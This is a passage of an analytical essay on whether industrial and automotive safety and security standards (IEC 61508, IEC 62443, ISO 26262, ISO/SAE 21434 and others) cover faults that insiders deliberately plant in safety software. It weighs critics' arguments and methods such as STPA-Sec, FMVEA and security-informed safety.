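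ISO is preparing a third edition of ISO 26262, and forecasts of its release date conflict. UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) predicted 2027. Omnex's *Automotive Standards Update* gives the second quarter of 2028, with the draft international standard, the version on which national bodies vote, due at the end of 2027. ISO's records show faster progress than Omnex's schedule. The page for Part 7 dates from the working-draft stage, and comments on the working draft of Part 1 closed on 3 March 2026. On 14 October 2026 ISO opened a twelve-week vote on the draft international standard for Part 8, which covers supporting processes. ISO's record for Part 10, the guidelines, has the same date.

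Those votes end in early January 2027, so the 2018 edition remains in force and a new one could appear later in 2027. The scope of both drafts still limits the standard to hazards from malfunctioning behaviour and doesn't mention malicious acts.

### Reasons for keeping the two apart

Attackers adapt to the measures they expect, unlike physical causes of accidents such as rising pressure in a tank. A saboteur who learns that testers will send undocumented values over the network can use a date as the trigger instead. If the testers also set the clock forward, the saboteur can require both a date and a value. According to IEC, the requirements against systematic faults rest on judgement and practical experience in industry. That experience is mostly of people making mistakes, so it is a poorer guide to what a saboteur who has read the standard will do to get around it.

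An attacker can also invalidate a hazard analysis without touching the safety function. *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* gives the example of a reactor that experience suggests will overheat no more than once a year, until malicious interference makes it overheat daily. The same could happen to the tank. The figure of one burst in 50,000 years depends on the pressure rising dangerously only once in ten years. If someone raises it to a dangerous level every day and the shutdown still fails on 1 in 5,000 demands, the tank bursts after 5,000 days on average, which is less than 14 years. The shutdown function would still meet its specification, so better reviews and tests of its software would not help, and the only remedy would be to keep the intruder out.

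Threats also change after a product is released. The safety case for the shutdown function remains valid while the equipment and its use stay the same, but a security assessment can become outdated even if nothing in the plant has changed, because someone elsewhere has published a way past the password check. This is a good reason to give vulnerabilities to a team that monitors new threats and issues patches, but it applies less well to planted faults. The backdoor is in the product from the first day, though the number of people who know the trigger may change later.

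Security also needs its own expertise. According to the chapter, IEC 61511 requires access control but gives no guidance on who should have access. A plant might choose its security guards, since it already trusts them with the gates. Guards can check each other by patrolling in pairs, but when one uses a keyboard, the other may not see what is being typed. A chemical engineer could easily overlook this. A supplier's development office likewise needs somebody who knows how a developer might get code into a release without a colleague noticing.

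The argument from speed is less convincing, because security standards change slowly too. IEC (2010) published the current edition of Part 1 in April 2010, so any security requirements in it would now be more than 16 years old, and the 2025 draft proposed to leave the third edition unchanged until 2028. But Omnex expects the revision of ISO/SAE 21434 in 2029, eight years after the first edition and a year after the date it gives for ISO 26262. Patches and warnings about new attacks do come out quickly, but a safety standard could require companies to act on them without listing the attacks itself.

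### The attacker as a third dimension of risk

A more theoretical reason comes from an exchange on the safety engineers' mailing list. Martyn Thomas asked whether IEC 61508 had anything on the insider threat. Ricque (2015), a programme manager at the defence company Sagem, answered in *Fault, Failure and Reliability Again (short)* that it didn't yet, and that people were trying hard to keep safety and security separate, "probably for legal and liability issues". Ricque offered this explanation as a guess. If it is right, the division partly reflects a wish to avoid blame, and we would learn little from it about planted faults themselves.

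Ricque then explained that safety engineers place a risk in a table with two dimensions, probability and consequence, while security engineers need a third, the attacker. For the backdoor in the shutdown function, the consequence is a burst tank regardless of who wrote the code, but the probability depends on the person. A trainee whose every change goes to two reviewers is unlikely to succeed, while a senior developer who approves the final release might succeed in an afternoon. An analysis that covers only the software and its development process has no place to record this difference.

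Thomas had applied this point to safety cases, arguing that the probability of a catastrophic failure may depend more on how much someone wants to cause it than on how the supplier developed the system. The SIL scheme assumes that more rigorous development leads to fewer dangerous failures. That assumption fails if the person doing the rigorous development also plants a fault.

This is probably the best reason for a separate method of analysis, but it doesn't establish that planted faults fall outside the systematic category. Engineers can't calculate the probability of an honest programming mistake either, and IEC 61508 still includes such mistakes in that category. Their probability also depends on the programmer's skill and state of mind, but analysts don't add a third dimension to account for these factors.

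Ricque still suspected that there would be something to standardise where safety and security meet, picturing safety functions as the rows of a table and security measures, such as firewalls and network zones, as its columns. In the same exchange, Ladkin agreed that IEC 61508 needed updating to take account of the interaction and was leading an informal working group on it. Eleven years later, the third edition's only binding requirements on malicious acts are still those in the hazard and risk analysis.

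### Whether a scope clause can classify a fault

The main objection to this view is that a rule about who writes the requirements doesn't determine the type of fault. The third edition's scope concerns requirements "for malevolent action". It doesn't mention how to classify the resulting failures, which depends on the definitions in Part 4.

IEC 61508 excludes other things from its scope without changing what they are. The 2025 draft, for example, doesn't cover hazards from the equipment itself, such as electric shock. If a designer lets a live wire touch the metal case of the tank's controller, other standards deal with the danger to a technician who touches the case, but the wire is still in the wrong place because of a design fault.

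Human factors are an even closer comparison. According to the third edition's list of changes, the requirements for both human factors and security concern only the hazard and risk analysis, and readers must look to external guidance for the rest. Yet the standard gives human error as its example of what causes systematic failures. If leaving detailed requirements to external guidance excluded a cause from that category, human error would be excluded too.

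According to the introduction to ISO 21448, the functional insufficiencies that the standard covers could be interpreted as systematic faults. ISO gives them their own standard because they need different measures. By the same reasoning, a backdoor could be a systematic fault and still need the measures in ISO/SAE 21434.

A supporter of the view can reply that the label is then of little use. It makes sense to call a mistake a systematic fault because most of IEC 61508 consists of measures that catch mistakes, such as reviews, tests and rules on competence. The standard has no such measures aimed at malice, so meeting its requirements is poor evidence that the shutdown function is free of sabotage, whatever failure figure the supplier claims.

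That reply is strong on what the supplier may claim but weaker on what the safety team must do, because the exclusion doesn't exempt any code from the ordinary requirements. If a reviewer finds lines that keep the valve open above 10 bar, the software doesn't meet its specification and the supplier has to correct it before release. The reviewer can reject the lines without knowing whether the developer wrote them maliciously or forgot to delete a test command.

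## The view that planted faults fall between the two sets of standards

In 2015 Martyn Thomas asked whether IEC 61508 covered the insider threat. The security clauses of the 2010 edition mention "malevolent or unauthorised action" but don't name insiders. Someone who finds no answer in the security standards either will conclude that a planted fault falls under neither set. On this view, the safety team at the supplier of the shutdown system assumes that security specialists have dealt with malice, the specialists concentrate on keeping outsiders away from the code, and neither team watches the developer who is authorised to change it.

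### Ladkin's criticism

Thomas put the question to Ladkin, whose working group on updating IEC 61508 for security had only one other member, a PhD student. Funding for much of the group's work wasn't assured.

Two years later, in the chapter *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016*, Ladkin went through the security clauses of both standards one by one and compared them with weaknesses that the think tank Chatham House had found at nuclear power plants. These include control-room staff charging phones from USB ports, default passwords, software updates that contain malware, and insiders, by whom Ladkin means authorised employees of the operator who deliberately try to cause harm. Security experts consider insiders one of the greatest threats. Ladkin concludes that the two standards' requirements would not eliminate any of the weaknesses, but leaves the reader to work through the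 details.

That conclusion is a little harsh for an insider at the plant. IEC 61511 requires access protection on the interface through which engineers change the shutdown program, and a worked example in its guidelines adds software that records each change, who made it, and when. An engineer at the chemical plant who tampered with the program would therefore probably leave a trace. The plant's records would not show the supplier's developer inserting the backdoor, because they begin when the controller arrives with the backdoor already in it. The insider in Ladkin's chapter works for the operator, so the chapter is only indirect evidence about a developer at the supplier.

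In 2019 Ladkin proposed changing "should" to "shall" in two places in the third edition of IEC 61508, which would make the analysis of security weaknesses compulsory (Ladkin, 2019, *IEC 63069, and Cybersecurity in IEC 61508*). The security requirements would then have to address the weaknesses found, and somebody would have to fulfil those requirements. Ladkin called the change minimal because it left the methods to other publications. A rival proposal would have excluded cybersecurity from IEC 61508 altogether, even from the hazard and risk analysis.

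The committee seems to have settled between the two proposals. The scope that IEC put to the final vote keeps the binding requirements in the hazard and risk analysis, which the rival proposal would have removed, but does not require anyone to carry out the security measures. Suppose the analysis for the tank finds that one developer could release shutdown software alone, and the engineers write a requirement that a second person must approve each release. Ladkin's proposal would have let the safety assessor demand evidence that the supplier obeyed this rule, but under the third edition's scope the assessor can insist only that the engineers considered the danger.

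In 2022 Ladkin blamed this outcome on engineers who know the threat only superficially and on large companies "manoeuvring" around responsibility and liability (*IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published*). Ricque had also guessed seven years earlier that liability was a reason. Both knew the committee's work well, but neither offers documents to support the explanation, and Ladkin had lost the argument. Ladkin recalls a senior safety engineer at a very large company saying that nobody could do anything effective about Triton, malware used against a petrochemical plant's safety controllers in 2017. Ladkin disagrees. Intruders installed Triton while the plant was running, so the remark is evidence of fatalism about intruders rather than about developers who plant faults.

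### An insider is an authorised person

In the safety standards, the gap might lie between two items in the scope of the 2025 draft of IEC 61508-1. One requires engineers to analyse malevolent actions, and the other excludes precautions against "unauthorized persons". A developer who writes a backdoor is authorised, so on a literal reading the exclusion does not apply and the analysis must cover what the developer does.

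The committee may have meant the two items to cover the same people. The exclusion ends with a cross-reference to item k, which is about sector standards and is unrelated. The item on security policies was m in the 2010 edition and is n in IEC's draft, so the items have probably moved down by one letter and the reference should now point to l, the item on malevolent actions. If so, the committee wanted engineers to analyse malicious acts and look elsewhere for the precautions, and wrote "unauthorized persons" without thinking of employees.

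A supplier gains little from the literal reading. The draft doesn't exclude precautions against insiders, but that doesn't mean it requires them. The general disclaimer on malevolent action has no exception for authorised people, and another item excludes security policies, which include most precautions against insiders. An engineer who identifies the developer as a danger will therefore find no binding requirement in IEC 61508 written for it.

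The third edition does add more detailed requirements on the competence of the people involved, according to IEC's list of changes. These requirements help prevent mistakes, such as a programmer confusing bar with pounds per square inch, but they may not stop a competent saboteur.

### Whether the protected environment includes the development site

IEC 61508's third edition refers readers to a technical report, IEC TR 63069, *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (2019), for guidance on coordinating safety and security. The report's main concept is the "security environment", an area in which all relevant security countermeasures are in place and effective. Security specialists establish this environment. Under the report's first guiding principle, safety engineers then evaluate the safety functions on the assumption that the countermeasures work.

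Critics attacked this assumption before the report came out. Ladkin (2018), in *"Protected" Environments*, imagines a control computer in one building, the machine it controls in another, and a cable with a few repeaters between them. If the engineers may assume that the cable is secure, they need a checksum to detect corrupted messages but no encryption. An employee who can reach a repeater can then intercept the messages and substitute others. Standards are supposed to reflect what engineers can already do, so Ladkin asks whether anybody knows of a real civilian safety system with an impenetrable environment.

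Ladkin (2019), in *IEC TR 63069*, adds that nothing in the report requires anyone to check whether the security analysis is complete. The European telecommunications standards body ETSI uses the same term differently, for a description that lists the threats and the people or things that might carry them out. A safety engineer can check whether such a list includes "developer at the supplier". IEC's version gives the engineer only an assurance that the countermeasures are effective.

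The wording suggests that this assurance does not extend to the supplier's office. According to clause 4.2, which Ladkin quotes, the countermeasures provide a protected environment "for operations of the safety functions", and the shutdown function operates at the chemical plant. The clause then lists countermeasures at the perimeter, between functional units and at the units themselves, which sounds like installed equipment. It doesn't mention where people write the software.

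Other passages, however, allow a careful reader to extend the environment to the supplier, though they don't require it. IEC includes product suppliers among the intended readers, and the report has a chapter of recommendations for stages of the life cycle. Its definition of an industrial control system includes personnel who can affect the safe operation of a process, which taken literally includes the developer. "All relevant" countermeasures could also include a rule about who approves code. But the definition of a control system also lists controllers, sensors, networks and operating interfaces, all of which are found in a plant.

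On the more natural reading, a safety engineer who follows the report may assume that the plant is secure but has no grounds for assuming that the developer was honest. Nobody has to notice the difference. If the backdoor's trigger is a date, every countermeasure in the plant can work perfectly and the valve will still stay open. The comparable specification for machinery, IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2023), also starts from vulnerabilities in the control system that a threat can exploit, but a date-triggered backdoor works without anyone exploiting anything after delivery.

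The report's definition of an inside attack, which comes from IEC 62443, has a similar weakness. An insider is someone with authorised access to a system's resources who uses them in a way that the person who granted the access didn't approve. A developer who plants a fault is therefore an insider if the system is the supplier's code repository, but not if it is the plant's shutdown system, which the developer has no access to. A security analyst who treats the plant as the system will list operators and maintenance engineers, but could easily leave out the developer.

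IEC TR 63069 is only guidance, so no supplier has to adopt its assumption. In *A Comment on IEC TR 63069*, Thomas (2020), who had asked the original question, calls the document a misleading guide to the cybersecurity that safety-critical systems need. Ladkin (2020), in *IEC TR 63069, Security Environments and Security-Risk Analysis*, argues that its notion of a security environment is too strong and its method of risk analysis incomplete.

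DIN's *Framework for safety and security*, a German project begun in April 2025, is meant to produce a successor to the report, a technical specification with "requirements and recommendations" on using IEC 61508 and IEC 62443 together. In 2022, Ladkin described the proposed specification as not much different from the report. The text may well have changed since then, but if the two are still similar, suppliers might have to follow the assumption of a secure environment to claim conformity.

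IEC has tried a joint approach before. Its 18-page *Lifecycle requirements for functional safety and security for IACS* (2020) gave requirements and suggestions for coordinating safety and security work at typical stages of a project. IEC withdrew the document in January 2025. That doesn't necessarily reflect on its contents, because IEC normally converts or withdraws provisional documents of this type within a few years.

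### What IEC 62443-4-1 requires of a supplier

The claim that planted faults fall between the standards also depends on what the security standards cover. The relevant part of IEC 62443 is 4-1, on secure product development. CENELEC's *EN IEC 62443-4-1:2018/prAA:2026* (2026), a draft European amendment, makes clear that Part 4-1 applies only to companies that develop and maintain products, not to system integrators or users. Part 4-1 is therefore the security standard most likely to cover the developer in the supplier's office.

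The contents list of *Security for industrial automation and control systems* shows that its chapter on security management has separate requirements for file integrity, the development environment and private keys. The file integrity requirement is that the supplier provide a way to verify the product's program files, such as a digital signature. This protects the plant if someone alters the software during delivery. It doesn't help against the backdoor, because the saboteur's lines were already there when the supplier signed the release, so the plant would find the signature valid.

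The requirement on private keys has much the same limit. The supplier must protect the keys it uses to sign code, so a developer can't secretly build and sign their own version. But a saboteur whose lines are in the official version doesn't need the keys, because a colleague will sign that version as part of their normal work.

The requirement for development environment security comes closest to addressing the problem. The supplier must have procedural and technical controls that protect the product during development, production and delivery. The requirement isn't limited to protection from outsiders, and requiring a second person to approve every change to the shutdown software would be a sensible way to meet it. But the supplier could choose other controls, such as locked doors, personal accounts and a firewall around the code repository, which wouldn't stop an authorised author from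 planting a fault. The standard separately requires change control with a log, which would show afterwards who made the change.

The supplier must identify and manage the security risks of bought-in components. If another company writes a component specially for the product and that component could affect security, the company's development process must also meet IEC 62443-4-1. Its developers would then work under the same rules as the supplier's own, and the company would have the same freedom to choose the controls. The requirement to meet IEC 62443-4-1 doesn't extend to the makers of ordinary commercial components.

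The supplier must also review its code for security problems and have people independent of the developers test it. These requirements apply regardless of who wrote the code or why. A reviewer can find the backdoor by asking why the software does something special when it receives one particular 32-bit value. However, reviewers work from the security requirements, the coding rules and a threat model that mainly covers attacks on the finished product. They don't have to treat the code's author as a possible attacker.

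IEC 62443-4-1 covers planted faults, but in general terms. Its controls could address an authorised author who plants a fault, but this is one of many dangers to the product, and a supplier could meet the standard's wording without addressing it. At the lower levels of the standard's maturity model, a supplier may also have written a process down without having shown that staff follow it consistently.

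The wording may change soon. The comment period on a draft second edition ended in December 2025, according to the entry for IEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems*. A European draft amendment from March 2026 would align the current edition with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products.

### What ISO/SAE 21434 requires of a car supplier

The automotive security standard, ISO/SAE 21434, is less specific. LDRA, a company that sells software-testing tools, explained in 2022 that it sets goals without detailing how to reach them. The standard covers all of a car's electrical and electronic systems and the whole supply chain in 81 pages, while the software part of ISO 26262 alone takes 66. It also has no equivalent of the ASIL to match the amount of checking to how critical the software is. At the brake supplier, ISO 26262 would require the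 strictest methods for software rated ASIL D, but ISO/SAE 21434 doesn't specify how many people must examine a change to that software.

Its organisational requirements include a cybersecurity policy, clear responsibilities, a culture that takes security seriously, and an independent audit of the company's processes. Under the provision most relevant to a planted fault, a company should keep its work products under an information security management system, for example on a server that protects them from unauthorised alteration. This is a recommendation, so the brake supplier can ignore it and still conform. The word "unauthorised" also causes the same difficulty as in the IEC draft, since the developer of the brake software is authorised to alter it.

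The standard requires a customer to evaluate whether a supplier can do the security work, and the two must agree on who does which part. A carmaker could use that agreement to require that two people approve every change to the brake software, but it could also sign an agreement that covers only encryption and updates.

The manufacturer needs a production plan that includes measures against unauthorised alteration. These would help against a factory worker who loads different software into the brake controllers. They would not help if a developer had already added the backdoor, because a production line that follows the plan would still copy it into every car.

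Carmakers do face an outside check. LDRA notes that UN Regulation 155 has required a cybersecurity management system for the approval of vehicle types since 2022 and cites ISO/SAE 21434 as a reference. The regulation's annex of threats lists insider attacks, but as staff abusing their privileges in connection with the servers that support cars on the road, rather than as developers planting faults.

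### Coverage by type of attacker

The table compares four people or organisations that might make the shutdown function fail. The safety standards in it are IEC 61508 and IEC 61511, and the security standard is IEC 62443. An outsider in the supply chain is someone who breaks into the supplier's or a subcontractor's computers and alters the code before release.

| Attacker | What the safety standard requires | What the security standard requires | Who checks |
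|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder in service | Identify hazards from malevolent action; in process plants, also assess the security risks and design for resilience | Protect the installed system to the chosen security level | The plant owner, often with a security assessor |
| Outsider in the supply chain | Ordinary reviews and tests of the software | Protect the development environment, files and signing keys; manage the risks of bought-in components | A security assessor, who examines the supplier's process |
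| Insider at the developer | Ordinary reviews and tests, with some independence between people | The same controls, which may or may not restrict authorised authors; security review and independent testing | A safety assessor for the function and a security assessor for the process |
| The manufacturer itself | Independent assessment of evidence that the manufacturer supplies | Controls that the manufacturer chooses and runs | Outside assessors, who depend largely on the manufacturer's records |

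The standards cover intruders best, since both sets were written with intruders in mind. They cover outsiders in the supply chain fairly well, because the controls in IEC 62443-4-1 are mostly meant to keep such people out. Insiders face several checks, but whether any of these restricts what an authorised author can do depends on the supplier. When a manufacturer sabotages its own product, the attacker runs the controls, and requiring two approvals achieves nothing if both people have orders to approve.

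### Missing requirements, optional wording or the hand-over

Both sets of standards lack requirements for faults planted by the manufacturer, because almost everything in them depends on the company wanting its product to work. It is too strong to say the same of faults planted by an insider. IEC 62443-4-1 requires protection during development, and an assessor could reasonably object if one developer can release safety software alone. However, the standards lack an explicit rule that would require the assessor to object, such as a ban on developers approving their own changes to a safety function.

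Optional wording is a bigger problem. A supplier can conform to IEC 61508 without conforming to IEC 62443-4-1, because IEC 61508 mentions the IEC 62443 series only in notes, as a source of requirements or guidance. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 recommends a threat analysis but does not require one, and the most relevant provision in ISO/SAE 21434 is also a recommendation. Ladkin's two changes from "should" to "shall" would have helped, but they would not have been enough by themselves, since engineers can limit a compulsory threat analysis to the plant and never consider the supplier's staff.

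A supplier can meet every requirement and still leave the gap open, which suggests that the hand-over between assessors matters most. In one example of this hand-over, a safety specification from the OPC Foundation, which writes communication standards for industrial equipment, requires a suitable security environment and a threat and risk analysis under IEC 62443 for the final application. Its compliance tests do not cover security, on the assumption that the underlying mechanisms already provide enough. This division of labour is reasonable for encryption, but the people who analyse the final application see a finished product with a certificate and cannot see who wrote its code.

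The same thing could happen with the tank. A safety assessor confirms that the valve closes above 10 bar and that the supplier followed the methods for SIL 3, and treats sabotage as a matter for IEC 62443. A security assessor visits the supplier, finds a documented process for protecting the development environment, and samples records from a few products, but may not know which files contain the shutdown function or that a single senior developer approves its releases. The plant owner receives both certificates and covers only firewalls and passwords in the security assessment that IEC 61511 requires. All three have done what the standards describe, but none of them has checked who could change the shutdown function alone.

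The view is therefore about half right. A general duty to protect the product during development covers planted faults, and the safety reviews apply to malicious code as well as to mistakes. But the safety case doesn't have to include evidence of whether that duty was met for a particular safety function. For cars, LDRA suggests that engineers could run the hazard and threat analyses together with a single template, and even use the same test team for both. LDRA sells tools for this kind of work, but the suggestion is sound. It would also help, as a smaller step, if the safety assessor gave the security assessor a list of the files that implement the shutdown function, asked who can change them without a second person's approval, and put the answer in the safety case.

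## The view that hazard analysis should not depend on motive

If planted faults are missed in the hand-over between safety and security teams, one remedy is to stop dividing the analysis between them. People who take this view care little whether the developer's backdoor counts as a systematic failure. They want engineers to list every way the valve could stay open above 10 bar and address each one, whether the cause is a cracked joint, a wrong unit, a forgotten test command or a saboteur.

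### Ladkin's argument about consequences

Ricque had said that security needs a third dimension, the attacker. Ladkin (2015) replied in *EC 61508 and cybersecurity* that an unwanted event may be chance or deliberate, but "the consequences are determined exactly the same way by the system properties". For example, if a tank's shutdown software ignores the sensor, the valve stays open and the tank bursts at the same pressure, regardless of who wrote the code or why.

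For the analysis, Ladkin suggests turning some of the possible events into "quasi-Booleans" and tracing their effects through the usual graph of causes. A Boolean is a value that is either true or false. Ladkin doesn't spell out the method, but the tank shows how it could work. Let s be the chance that the shared software ignores the pressure when it rises. The shutdown fails if both channels break down independently, which happens on 1 in 10,000 demands, or if the software ignores the pressure:

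P(shutdown fails) = 1 − (1 − 1/10,000) × (1 − s)

For an accidental fault that acts on 1 in 1,000 occasions, this gives the earlier figure of about 1 in 900. For sabotage, the engineer uses the same formula but sets s to 1 instead of estimating it, on the assumption that the trigger has arrived. The shutdown then fails on every demand.

This is a good argument for drawing the graph only once, but it doesn't make intent irrelevant. The calculated probability rises from 1 in 10,000 to certainty when the engineer changes s from 0 to 1, and the graph doesn't show which value to use.

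Motive also affects which causes engineers examine. If the shutdown system receives one corrupted message a day, containing a random 32-bit value, the value of the forgotten test command would turn up about once in 12 million years. An engineer considering only accidents could reasonably leave it out, but a saboteur can send that value on the first day. An analysis that ignores motive therefore has to keep causes that would be extremely unlikely as accidents, or it will exclude the backdoor during initial screening.

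### STPA-Sec

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method that treats accidents as failures of control, which can happen even when no part has broken. In *Systems thinking for safety and security*, Young and Leveson (2013) extended it to security as STPA-Sec. They wanted analysts to focus less on the threat and more on the structure that let the system become vulnerable. STPA's definition of an accident is broad enough to cover security. Slides from AVIATE (2024), a University of Illinois project, define an accident as any undesired and unplanned event that results in a loss, and explicitly include intentional losses.

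An analyst begins with the unacceptable losses, such as a death or a destroyed tank, and then names the dangerous state that leads to them, here a pressure above 10 bar while the valve is open.

The analyst then draws the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands and what information comes back. The shutdown software commands the valve and receives pressure readings from the sensor. Plant technicians configure the software, and managers supervise the technicians. The drawing can extend to the supplier, where a manager decides what code the developers may release.

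For each command, the analyst considers four ways in which it could be unsafe. For "close the valve", they might be these:

| How the command is unsafe | Example at the tank |
|---|---|
| Missing when needed | The pressure passes 10 bar and the valve stays open |
| Given when it does harm | The valve slams shut on a technician who is repairing it |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The valve closes after the tank has begun to split |
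| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The valve reopens while the pressure is still high |

In the last step, the analyst identifies scenarios that could produce each unsafe command. The valve might stay open because a cracked joint makes the sensor read zero, because a programmer entered 145, because an intruder forged the reading, or because a developer added code that ignores it. The analyst considers intentional acts only at this step. The earlier steps are the same as in a safety analysis, so STPA-Sec comes close to putting Ladkin's argument into practice.

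One measure can then cover several scenarios. A spring-loaded relief valve lets gas out when the pressure gets too high. It contains no software, so it protects the tank from the wrong unit, the forged reading and the backdoor, and nobody has to guess what the developer wanted. The view is most persuasive in cases like this, although not every system has such a simple mechanical backup.

The analysis covers the developer only if the diagram includes the supplier. "Approve the release" is then also a command, and it is unsafe when the release contains code that keeps the valve open. The analyst would ask how a manager could approve such a release, and would soon find that one senior developer can release code alone. An analyst who diagrams only the plant will miss this. The same problem arises with IEC 62443's definition of an insider.

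The last step also takes imagination, because STPA gives no guidance on inventing attacks. Attacks depend on the attacker's goals and abilities and on where the system is exposed, so Young and Leveson want security, operations and domain experts on the same team.

The analysis also does not produce a failure figure to compare with the SIL. *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026) notes a similar limit: a method that combines STPA with a US framework for threats and vulnerabilities treats safety as a problem of control rather than reliability.

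### FMVEA

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works in the opposite direction, from the parts upwards. The US Department of Defense developed it in the 1950s for military hardware. In *Security Application of Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, Schmittner, Gruber and colleagues add attacks to FMEA and call the result failure mode, vulnerabilities and effects analysis (FMVEA).

The analyst divides the system into components and lists each one's failure modes (the ways it can fail) and threat modes (the ways someone can abuse it). Schmittner and colleagues take six generic threat modes from Microsoft's STRIDE model: spoofing an identity, tampering with data, repudiation, disclosing information, denying service and gaining extra privileges. For every mode, the analyst then records the effect on the system, its severity, its possible causes and its likelihood. Unlike a failure mode,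 which needs only a cause, a threat mode needs both a vulnerability and someone to exploit it.

For the shutdown function, two rows of the analysis might look like this, turned on their side:

| | Failure mode | Threat mode |
|---|---|---|
| Component | Shutdown software | Shutdown software |
| Mode | Compares the pressure with the wrong limit | Tampering: ignores the pressure after a trigger |
| Effect | Valve stays open above 10 bar | Valve stays open above 10 bar |
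| Severity | Catastrophic | Catastrophic |
| Cause | A programmer enters 145 in a field measured in bar | A developer who can release code alone adds the lines |
| Likelihood | No measured rate | A score for the attack |

The effect and severity are identical, as Ladkin's argument predicts. Even the columns overlap slightly, because the list of possible attackers that Schmittner and colleagues use includes "unintentional errors and omissions" among insiders' aims.

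In an FMEA, the choice of component matters more than the motive. If the analyst treats each of the two channels as a component, the planted fault looks harmless, because channel B still closes the valve when channel A ignores the pressure, and vice versa. FMEA considers one cause at a time, and Schmittner and colleagues concede that FMVEA could therefore overlook multi-stage attacks. *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods* (2025), which compares three safety-only methods, likewise does not credit FMEA with covering multiple failures or interactions between components. The analyst gets the right answer only by entering the shared software as one component, as in the table.

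The attack score is the sum of four ratings from 1 to 3. Two describe the attacker's motivation and capabilities, and the others describe how easily someone can reach the system over a network and how common its technology is. Schmittner and colleagues apply this score to a test stand for engines. In the worst case, an attacker with physical access poses as a measuring device and intercepts changes to the device's settings, which could destroy the engine and the stand. This attack scores 8 out of 12 for an insider and 7 for a hacker, because the insider is less capable but far more motivated.

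The score suits planted faults less well. The developer of the shutdown software might get 3 for motivation and 3 for capabilities. The controller might get 2 for being on a private network and 2 for being commercially available, which brings the total to 10. If the plant disconnects the controller from every network, the total falls to 9, but a backdoor triggered by a date works just as well without a network. The reachability rating assumes that the attacker still has to get into the finished system, whereas the developer can insert the backdoor while writing the software.

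### An electronic throttle analysed twice

In *A Systematic Way to Incorporate Security in Safety Analysis*, Lisova, Čaušević and colleagues at Mälardalen University in Sweden tested how adding attacks changes a safety analysis. Their example was an electronic throttle, which replaces the mechanical accelerator cable with a pedal sensor, an engine control unit and a motorised throttle. They analysed one hazardous event, unintended acceleration on a motorway, first with unintentional faults only and then with malicious attacks.

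ISO 26262 derives the ASIL from the severity of the harm, the driver's exposure to the situation and the controllability, meaning how easily the driver can avoid the harm. In this example the ratings were as follows:

| | Unintentional faults only | With attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | S3, life-threatening or fatal | "S3+", because an attack could affect many cars at once |
| Exposure | E4, high | E4, high |
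| Controllability | C1, simple to control | C1 to C3, depending on what else the attacker can reach |
| Result | ASIL B | ASIL D |

In the first analysis, the driver can brake, use the clutch or turn off the engine. An attacker might disable the brakes before making the car accelerate, so controllability is worse. ISO 26262 has no severity rating above S3, so the increase from ASIL B to ASIL D comes entirely from the assumption that the attacker might disable the brakes.

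The second analysis added no new hazards because the throttle does so little, so the result isn't evidence that attacks never create them. It did change how strictly engineers would have to develop the same function. Lisova and colleagues point out that the lower hardware failure rate that comes with ASIL D does not protect against malicious faults. They would let the ordinary safety analysis set that rate and use the higher level to demand more of the development process, such as separating the throttle from the brakes or adding penetration tests. They also mention checking that insiders can't put something into the hardware that an outsider could later use, which would effectively be a deliberately inserted fault.

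The attacker in the example can load new software into a car, in a workshop or through an internet update. But if a saboteur at the throttle's supplier plants code that can affect only the throttle, the driver can still brake, so controllability remains C1 and the function stays at ASIL B. The rating rises to ASIL D only if the saboteur can also interfere with the brakes.

A single simplified example, chosen and rated by the people who propose the method, can show that attacks may change a rating, but not how often they do or whether another team would give the same ratings. The example also doesn't quite fit the view it illustrates, because the engineers had to consider the attacker to rate the hazard, even though the hazard is the same with or without one.

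### Security-informed safety

In Britain, the most developed form of this approach is called "security-informed safety". Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud (2013), in *Security-Informed Safety*, start from an existing safety case and examine how security affects each of its claims. They hold that the hazards stay the same, but that engineers may have to reassess how likely a hazard is to end in an accident, because they can no longer assume that everyone means well.

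Bloomfield and colleagues use the example of a safety case for a device such as a smart sensor or a medical infusion pump. The top-level claim is that the deployed device does its job. Below it are claims about configuration, training and future events, and a claim that the supply chain delivers a device equivalent to the one that assessors evaluated. They single out the supply chain claim as especially important for security.

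For the backdoor, however, the claim about the supply chain helps no more than a valid signature does, because the evaluated controller already contains the saboteur's code. The relevant claim is that someone has found and dealt with the product's vulnerabilities. Bloomfield and colleagues would widen it to cover threats during development, including tools that insert malicious code and people who deliberately fail to report what they find. If a tester finds the backdoor and says nothing, the safety case looks stronger than before because it now contains a clean test report.

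To support the revised claims, Bloomfield and colleagues propose an eight-step risk assessment that runs alongside the safety case. They designed it for systems that already have a safety case, so a supplier wouldn't have to start again. Engineers describe the system, identify threats, adjust their system models to account for those threats, and make a preliminary risk analysis. They then work out specific attacks, rank them with a focus on the worst consequences, review the defences, and report the results.

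This work led to codes of practice for railways and road vehicles, sponsored by the British government. Bloomfield, Bishop and colleagues (2018) explain in *Security-Informed Safety* that they wrote the codes mainly for safety engineers and recommended outcomes rather than particular methods. The National Protective Security Authority's *Rail Code of Practice for Security-Informed Safety* repeats that security threats typically change the likelihood of existing hazards rather than create new ones. It adds that a threat can make plausible a hazard that engineers had dismissed as incredible.

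Several of its recommendations would bear on a backdoor in, say, a signalling controller:

- A railway company should consider threats from its own staff, contractors and maintenance workers, and the possibility of malicious code in bought-in components.
- Suppliers should disclose any function that could compromise safety, such as a way to reprogram the device remotely.
- The customer should assert a right to audit the supplier's development environment.
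- Engineers who examine failed equipment should look for signs of a deliberate cause.

The last of these, unlike most measures in the standards, operates after release, by giving investigators a reason to ask whether a strange fault was really an accident. Disclosure is weaker because a supplier can't disclose a backdoor that its own developer has hidden from it.

The code also borrows a seven-level scale of attackers' sophistication. The top level is for state actors who tamper with products during design, development or manufacturing. The code suggests that engineers might presume it infeasible to prevent such attacks and rely on resilience and incident management. That advice could mislead a safety engineer, because the scale measures skill and resources, and a developer with the right to release software needs little of either to plant a fault.

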